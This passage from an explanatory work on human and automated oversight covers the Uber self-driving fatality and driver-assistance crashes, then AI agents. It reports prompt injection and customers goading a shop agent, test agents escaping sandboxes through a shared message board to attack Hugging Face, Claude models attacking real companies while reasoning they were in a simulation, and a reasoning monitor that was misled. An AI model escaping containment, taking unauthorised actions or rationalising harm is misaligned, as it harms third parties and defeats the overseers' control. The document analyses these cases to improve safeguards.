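| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
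| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; a one-second delay begins | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software tracked Herzberg the whole time but never detected that she was crossing. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving sideways. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operator training covered them and operators said they met them routinely.

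Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit, the software delayed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently.

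If the car had braked at the permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had reached full force at once, it would have hit her at under 20 miles an hour. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit her at about 35. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped very little. Uber later removed the delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and had the car brake hard even when this could only make a collision less severe.

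An attentive person could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculated that a driver who saw Herzberg as the car came out of a bend, 243 feet from her, could have stopped in time by starting to brake within 1.9 seconds. That figure seems slightly low, because the calculation appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking, although a braking car covers only half the distance it would at constant speed. The formula above gives about 2.6 seconds. When Vasquez looked up, she had roughly one second left, less than the braking time alone.

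### The safeguards Uber had removed

Uber's car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber had both switch off whenever its software was driving, because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

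In Volvo's simulation the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact. Earlier on the same trip, Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond to an alarm. The warning might therefore have come too late for her to avoid the crash, and the automatic braking would have mattered more.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Before that, one person watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber simplified the logging with a tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars with the same staff. If two people each look away a third of the time, independently of each other, both look away only a ninth of the time. A colleague in the next seat would also have noticed the operator using a phone.

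Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. A camera was recording her, but the investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her videos. Uber seldom checked any operator's videos, but over eleven months its checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. The company therefore knew that operators were looking at phones when it decided to rely on one person per car.

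### Who was held responsible

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber, and a year later they charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on a law journal's website.

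If Vasquez had been watching, she would have had two or three seconds to respond, so the article's question about whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly does not fit her case. It is more doubtful that a company can expect a person to watch a car for hours when it almost never needs help. Vasquez broke a clear rule and bears real blame for that, but Uber could have predicted that some of its operators would break it.

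### Why attention falls

Automation complacency is people's tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than they should, usually because it has worked well so far. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, and the agency concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

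A supervisor of a reliable system gets almost no feedback about lapses in attention. Looking away leads to an accident only if the system fails in those few seconds, so nearly every lapse seems harmless. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds and nothing happened.

Complacency can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its supervisor misses a tenth of the failures, which causes ten accidents. Engineers then cut the failures to ten a year, but the supervisor relaxes and misses half of them. Accidents fall only from ten to five. If the supervisor stops watching altogether, all ten failures cause accidents, as many as before the improvement.

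Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested the effect in a 1993 experiment, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for engine faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing faults that the system had missed. People whose only task was monitoring noticed nearly all of them.

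This suggests that Uber made matters worse by adding logging to the job of watching. It doesn't show that someone who only had to watch would stay alert, because the sessions lasted half an hour and a shift in a test car lasts much longer. A person with nothing else to do for hours may well pick up a phone.

### Taking back control

Supervisors are also slow to take over when clearly asked to. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator in which the car drove itself along a motorway and occasionally asked them to take control, never in an emergency. Drivers who had been watching the road took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. When they had been reading, the median rose to about 6.1 seconds.

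Drivers respond faster when they can see danger, so these times probably overstate the delay in an emergency. But the drivers knew they were in an experiment and got an unmistakable signal, whereas Vasquez heard nothing until a fifth of a second before impact. The spread of the times matters more than the median, because if a designer allows five seconds, roughly what a typical driver needs, nearly half of drivers will be late.

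### Driver assistance on public roads

Millions of car owners now do a version of Vasquez's job without her three weeks of training. Driver-assistance systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when needed.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs two crashes in early 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked.

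The Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. A camera on the steering column tracked his eyes, and the car warned him 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact that he was looking away from the road. After the second warning he still had about six seconds to start braking, but the warning gave no sign that a car was in the way. In the last five seconds he looked mostly at the navigation screen, for up to 1.6 seconds at a time, with brief glances at the road. He later told police that he believed a vehicle had stopped in the lane but that he had not seen it clearly.

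The car gave no further warning because its camera system issued one only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look elsewhere 96 per cent of the time without triggering a warning. The system recorded this driver as attentive until the crash.

Ford had also designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles an hour, because signs and bridges might cause false alarms. The separate emergency braking system could in principle respond, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the system to do so in such conditions. So the driver was the only dependable protection against a stopped car, yet the owner's manual did not mention the speed limit on the cruise control's response. Uber had likewise reduced false alarms by leaving the hardest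 cases to a person.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford using BlueCruise killed two people whose cars had stopped in the left lane. Its driver was drunk, probably using a phone, and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Ford's camera system could not tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

In each city, another driver had swerved around the same stopped cars moments earlier, though the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. The hazards were therefore avoidable, at least for attentive drivers.

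Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KTVZ. This is a weak defence, because the cars were working as designed when they failed to respond to stopped vehicles and allowed drivers to be distracted. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, so that looking back at the road for a fifth of a second no longer resets the count.

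A Florida jury went further in August 2025 and held Tesla partly liable for a crash involving an inattentive driver. In 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the $243 million verdict against Tesla.

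The jury found that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped enable driver inattention, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Jurors assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla, the financial site Parameter reports. Tesla argued that it should not be liable for a distracted driver's actions, and its appeal is pending. Business groups have also objected that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

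Some crashes that happen with such a system switched on are not failures of supervision. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 miles an hour and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving feature had been on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). Supervisors can use the same control to correct a machine's mistake or to override the machine when it is working properly.

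*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports crashes found in federal records, and the same caution applies to them. The companies' reports show that the system was in use, but officials redact much of the rest, so outsiders often cannot tell whether the software, the driver or neither was at fault. A federal investigation by NHTSA covers 3.2 million Teslas. The agency opened it after crashes in which the cars failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility, and in 2026 moved it to the stage that can lead to a recall.

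### When supervision works

Vasquez had intervened successfully less than 20 minutes before she failed to intervene in time. The car sounded an alarm because the software was about to hand back control, and she took over three seconds later. The alarm made it clear what she had to do, and no hazard was so close that three seconds was too long. In another Uber test car, an operator saw an oncoming vehicle enter the lane and steered away, hitting a parked car, which was presumably much better than a head-on collision. That operator had no alarm but was watching, and the danger was obvious.

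Successes like these rarely enter the public record, so counting crashes cannot show how often supervision works. A company can measure how often it works by staging harmless failures without warning and timing the response. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners check. Staged failures also let supervisors see failures more often, which should help against complacency.

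Supervisors also need permission to intervene when doing so may prove unnecessary. Vasquez could disengage the software by touching the brake, but Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. A careful operator who followed that instruction would have lost part of the two or three seconds available. At the trading firm Tyler Capital, by contrast, the head of trading could use the kill switch merely because monitoring had become unreliable.

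Slowing the system down gives a supervisor more time to intervene. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it limited its cars to 25 miles an hour. At that speed, a driver who sees a pedestrian 243 feet ahead has about six seconds to start braking, instead of 2.6. Uber also put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

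A human supervisor is an effective safeguard if a distracted person who reacts slowly could still respond in time. Such a person usually cannot stop a car going 45 miles an hour from hitting a pedestrian, and can never respond in time to a trading program that loses thousands of dollars a second. A safety driver may still prevent some accidents, but the organization running the system should plan as if nobody were supervising and give the machine a way to brake or stop on its own.

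The machine can also slow down when its supervisor doesn't respond, instead of continuing as if the supervisor had approved. If a BlueCruise driver ignores a series of increasingly urgent warnings, the car slows to about six miles an hour or stops completely. That is risky on a highway, where the two Fords hit stopped cars. It would be safer to begin slowing earlier and more gently, while the driver still has time to override the car.

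## Language-model agents among customers, attackers and live networks

Trading programs and driverless cars act mostly on measurements, such as prices and distances. A language-model agent acts on text, which almost anyone can write for it, so it can fail in ways that a driverless car cannot. A customer can talk it into a bad deal, a stranger can direct it through instructions on a web page, and it can mistake a real company for part of an exercise.

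### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent can only produce text. A surrounding program gives it a list of tools, such as a web search or an e-mail account, and carries out the requests the model writes. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order printer paper. The model writes a request for a web search, and the program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then processes all of that input again and writes a request to open a shop's page. This cycle repeats until the agent has placed the order.

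By that point the model is working from one long document containing its owner's standing instructions, the manager's request, the search results and the shop's page. Markers usually show where each part came from, and developers train models to obey the owner and to treat web pages only as information. But the model learned this distinction from examples, so it usually, though not always, respects it.

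Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software. They can send a website's database its commands separately from visitors' data, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, and adding one would be hard because an agent often has to act on what strangers write. For example, a shop's agent should consider a customer's e-mail asking for a refund but ignore one telling it to refund everybody, even though both are requests from outsiders.

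### A shop in an office

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the experiment, which the company set up with Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, had to manage the stock, set the prices and avoid bankruptcy.

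Willison quotes Claudius's instructions in a blog post also called *Project Vend*. The instructions were to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them, with a warning that Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could keep notes, search the web, change prices and chat with customers through Slack, a workplace messaging program.

The shop lost money over time. In a later post, Anthropic recalls that mischievous employees goaded Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

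The customers got cheap cubes by asking for them, as any customer may. They didn't need to break into anything or disguise an instruction, because the agent agreed to terms that a shopkeeper should refuse. This is probably a side effect of training language models to be helpful to whoever is writing to them. That training suits an assistant, whose user and owner usually want the same thing, but a shop's customer gains when the owner's price is too low.

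Trying to persuade the agent also takes little effort. If the shop earns $1 on a can of drink and loses $20 on a cube, one successful plea wipes out the profit on 20 cans. Customers can try another argument the next day if the first one fails, and they can tell colleagues which argument worked.

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models. They also gave Claudius an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies, according to The Decoder. The shop became profitable and largely stopped having weeks with negative margins, but The Decoder reported that the way it became profitable exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy.

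Because several things changed between the phases, the profit does not show how much the AI boss contributed. Such a boss may not be a strong safeguard. If it runs on a similar model, a customer who persuades the shopkeeper may be able to persuade the boss with the same argument, a common-mode failure. A price floor in the checkout software would be more dependable. If a cube cost the shop $60, the software could block any sale below $60, whatever the agent had promised. This would not stop customers from persuading the agent to buy stock that nobody wants, so the shop would also need a limit on each purchase the agent makes.

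Agents that buy face the same difficulty, because the seller writes the page they read. Sellers may also block these agents. Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping agent and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's, according to a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026).

### Orders hidden in the text

An attacker can plant the instructions for a prompt injection in an e-mail, a web page or a document. For example, if an agent sorts a company's e-mail, an attacker could send a message instructing it to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the invoices without stealing a password.

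Persuasion and prompt injection can look alike but need different remedies. Claudius was supposed to negotiate with its customers and did it badly, so better negotiating skills would have helped. The agent sorting the post was not supposed to take orders from the sender, so it needed to recognise that the message had no authority, however reasonable it sounded.

One text can also reach many agents. If a trick works once in a thousand attempts, a web page that 100,000 agents read will still fool about 100 of them. The number may be far higher if the agents run on the same model, because a text that fools one copy is likely to fool others doing the same task.

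Developers can train a model to ignore such text, or have a second program screen everything the agent reads. Both defences depend on a program recognising what a text is for, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through. Limiting what the agent can do if these defences fail is usually safer. An agent that can only draft replies, for example, cannot send the invoices anywhere. But the owner then has to read and send each draft, and may stop reading carefully, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings.

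Another design splits the work between two agents. One reads shops' web pages but can pass on only a price and a delivery date, as numbers. The other holds the payment card and never sees the pages. A dishonest shop can still report a false price, but it cannot tell the agent with the card to buy something else. However, the paying agent also misses any useful information besides the price and date, such as a note that the paper is the wrong size.

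### A message board among agents

Agents can also take instructions from each other. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had escaped their test environment and hundreds took part in the attack.

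OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it happened. The company was testing how well its models could break into computers, and had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. But the agents could fetch software from an internal store that had internet access. They found ways to leave messages for each other in the store and to make it send internet requests for them.

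| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store crash |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the store, and agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
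| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through them |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The store had turned many separate tests into a single system. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one finds it is about 63 per cent. If the agents are isolated, the others gain nothing from the discovery, but with a message board all 1,000 can use it.

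Most of the trouble came from tasks the agents could not do. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. The agents were looking for answers on other companies' computers. Most agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so continuing the attack could not improve their scores.

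Some agents recognised that they had no permission. One that aimed to run code on Hugging Face's system wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI cites this as an example of how agents could be manipulated because they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

That message influenced what an agent did even though its source had no authority, which is the same weakness that prompt injection attacks exploit. It was not such an attack, because no outsider wrote it, but anyone who had found a way to write on the board might have been able to direct the agents.

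By Perrow's stricter definition, this was not a normal accident, because part of the company had seen the warning signs. A team noticed the messages in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but the managers who handled the crash in July did not know what the messages meant. Like staff at Knight Capital, they fixed the problems they could see before they understood the fault. They closed one known route, removed exposed passwords and resumed testing.

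Kahn reports that, since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet. In June, according to TechSpot, an agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The Australian authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

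### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Nine days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. By 19 August every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

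In September Anthropic published a much fuller analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the outside firm that built the tests had misconfigured them and left the connection open. Axios points out that Anthropic's models therefore did not technically escape, whereas OpenAI's did.

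| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Concluded that it was using a copy of the entire internet, then recognised its mistake and stopped |
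| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied users' data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

In September, Anthropic withdrew the view in its first report that these cases were closer to operational failures. The company had accepted the models' statements that they were in a simulation, and it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. If a mistaken belief about being in a simulation had been the whole explanation, closing the connection and correcting the instructions would have fixed the problem completely.

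It changed its view partly because of an experiment in which researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and altered the evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

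Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It had seen the same tendency in an earlier business test, where Claude Fable 5 described price fixing as unethical and then found justifications for it. Both a programmed pricing rule and a language model can keep prices high, but the language model can also produce an argument for doing so, which may convince whoever is checking its work.

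The company identifies recklessness as a separate fault. An agent can be unsure whether a target is real and still behave carefully. Suppose finishing the exercise is worth $1,000 to the tester, and an attack on a real company would do $1 million of damage. The attack is then not worth making if the chance that the target is real exceeds one in a thousand. Mythos 5 sometimes responded to signs that a target was real by noting that its next step would work either way. This was true, but it didn't address the damage the step could do to a real target.

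Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but wrongly treated the attack as authorised. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Better instructions would therefore have helped this model a good deal. None of the original instructions listed the systems it was allowed to attack.

When Anthropic reran the internal research model's task from earlier points, the model continued the attack most of the time. In the original run it had stopped as soon as it recognised its mistake, which made it look like the best behaved of the three, but that single run was weak evidence of how it would usually behave.

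The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, and OpenAI's agents kept working on tasks that no model had ever solved. Driverless cars have a fallback for when they cannot continue. A test could give agents one too, by letting them report that a task is impossible and giving them some credit when they are right. The credit would have to be small, or agents would give up on hard tasks they could have solved.

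### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 case and ran several models in the simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

In this experiment they were right, which makes the 30 per cent hard to interpret. A model that correctly recognises a simulation and attacks a fictional company has done no harm, but a model that labels any situation a simulation when that allows it to continue would behave the same way in this test. A more convincing test helps only up to a point, because models that have been through many realistic simulations have good reason to suspect the next one.

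It therefore seems unwise to make safety depend on whether the agent can distinguish a simulation from the real internet. A list of permitted targets, enforced by the network, works equally well in both. It would have stopped all four Claude models, including the one that correctly identified its target as real.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. This is very likely true, but some tasks cannot be done in isolation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test of its own, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there too. The institute also told OpenAI about 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of a test that began on 25 July. Two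 of them involved an OpenAI model, according to OpenAI. A customer who wants an agent to book a flight has to let it use the internet, so the agent's restraint matters far more in ordinary use than in an isolated test.

Ordinary use is also less likely to provoke such behaviour, because the testers had told these models to attack something and had switched off safeguards that come with the public versions. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and it found no attempt by the models to hide their actions or work with other agents. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for at least eight weeks.

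### Reading a hundred thousand records

The Claude models worked slowly enough for a human to supervise. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, compared with 45 minutes at Knight Capital. A person who checked every few hours would have had several chances to stop them.

The difficulty was knowing which runs to look at. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six runs among roughly 141,000 test records, or about one in 23,500. Someone who spent a minute on each record would need 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Research on complacency shows that people are bad at noticing such rare events.

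Anthropic used Claude to read the records. The first search missed the fourth incident because it left out some tests that also had internet access. A second search narrowed about 481 million records to 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic then checked whether its current monitoring programs would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The programs that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably, and the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents. The program that screens risky actions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, would have blocked two. The test was favourable because the company already knew what it was looking for, but the results suggest that judging an agent by its actions works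 fairly well.

Another set of monitors reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. They caught the other cases but missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst of the three, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor also acts on text, so it could be misled for much the same reason as Claudius, even though nobody had written the text to deceive it.

### Two and a half hours, then 35 seconds

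OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced stricter isolation and monitoring, but another agent got out on 20 September.

This agent was practising an information-search task and was not supposed to have internet access. It found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up internet addresses. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

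Detection had improved greatly since July, when agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. One simple escape does not show how well the monitoring would work on a complicated one. But by far the longest delay now came after a person knew about the problem, as happened at Knight Capital after the exchange telephoned.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it closed the gap. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document why a major training run is safe before they continue it. In October, OpenAI announced that its most capable models would no longer have any internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

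The company also built Control Room, a central system for stopping its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that the system acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. According to the article, the delay arises because those computers store their permission to run for a short time before they check it again, and OpenAI is working to remove the delay.

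If someone had used this system as soon as a person acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have had less than 19 minutes on the internet instead of about two and three-quarter hours. But the 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice and understand the problem and decide to stop the run. Another OpenAI rule limits that time by requiring staff to stop the process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under that rule, the September run would have ended after about 45 minutes even if staff were still undecided.

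Thirty-five seconds is also a long time for a large group of agents to keep running after an order to stop. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on one mathematics problem. If each took an action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more actions before halting. At its average rate of loss, Knight Capital lost about $6 million every 35 seconds.

If Control Room breaks down, the models stop. This avoids what happened at Citigroup in 2021, when a software bug switched off a control and trading continued without it. But one fault could halt all the research that depends on Control Room. OpenAI can accept this because a paused experiment doesn't block anyone's way, unlike the hundred robotaxis that stopped together. The choice would be harder for agents handling payments or hospital appointments.

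### When the agents leave the laboratory

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation, because it does not think training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. It surrounds each experiment with three barriers and has groups of its strongest models continually try to get through them.

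Once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it loses much of this isolation and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. The model must first pass tests of its behaviour. The company then depends more on the model's training, on programs that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. Employees who use the company's programming agent must generally also use a reviewer program, which judges risky actions and refers them back to the employee.

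Such a reviewer should help against persuasion and prompt injection as well as recklessness, because an attempt to send confidential files to a stranger is suspicious whatever led to it. It would help less where the harmful action looks ordinary. Selling a metal cube is normal for a shop, so a reviewer would have to know the purchase price to see that the sale was at a loss.

Halting an agent also cannot undo what it has already done. Stopping Mythos 5 after it had published its malicious package would have kept it from using the stolen login, but other people's computers could still have installed the package until someone removed it.

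## Trading halts, order limits and other outside brakes

OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents escaped. A firm that slows its systems down before anything goes wrong may lose business to faster rivals, and in share trading even a very small delay can matter.

### Five millionths of a second

Dealers on an exchange post prices at which they will buy or sell, and news can instantly make those prices out of date. If a share is now worth £10.02 and a dealer still offers it at £10.00, the dealer tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy the share before it can. They have all seen the same news, so the outcome depends on who is fastest.

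These races are hard to see in ordinary market data, which leave out the losers' messages. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015, including every failed attempt to buy or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of them.

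The average race was worth only about £2, but the paper estimates that races across all the world's share markets are worth around $5 billion a year, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. Dealers pass the cost on by offering everyone slightly worse prices. The paper estimates that ending the races would make trading 17 per cent cheaper. The global figure is rough because it is extrapolated from one exchange, but the races on that exchange were counted directly.

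If one firm adds a safety check that takes a millisecond, it delays its orders by 100 to 200 times the usual winning margin. It then loses nearly every race and is slower to cancel its own outdated offers. If a regulator requires the same check of every firm, the firms finish in the same order as before and the check puts none of them at a disadvantage.

Another remedy is to make small differences in speed almost worthless. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price. Being 10 microseconds faster would then help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. Firms competing for the dealer's outdated offer would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up to the share's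 new value.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batches would also make small flash crashes less likely, because dealers would offer to trade more at each price. But a batch lasting a tenth of a second is far too short for a person to step in, and it would hardly have slowed the selling program of 2010, which set its pace by the minute. For control, the main benefit of batches is that a firm could spend a few milliseconds checking each order without losing money. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms that win the races have good reason to oppose the change. American exchanges still mostly trade continuously and rely on brakes.

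### Five brakes, from the inside out

The table lists the main brakes on American share trading, starting with the one closest to the trading program.

| Brake | Trigger | Who acts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Orders exceed a set price, size or total | The broker's software | Before the order leaves |
| Kill switch | Staff distrust a system, or losses reach a set level | The firm | Almost at once, after a decision that may take half an hour |
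| Price band | Buyers or sellers reach a limit around a share's recent average price | The exchanges | Blocks trades outside the band at once; pauses the share after 15 seconds |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | All the exchanges together | Normally seconds |
| Cancellation | A trade's price was clearly wrong | The exchanges | After the trade, often hours later |

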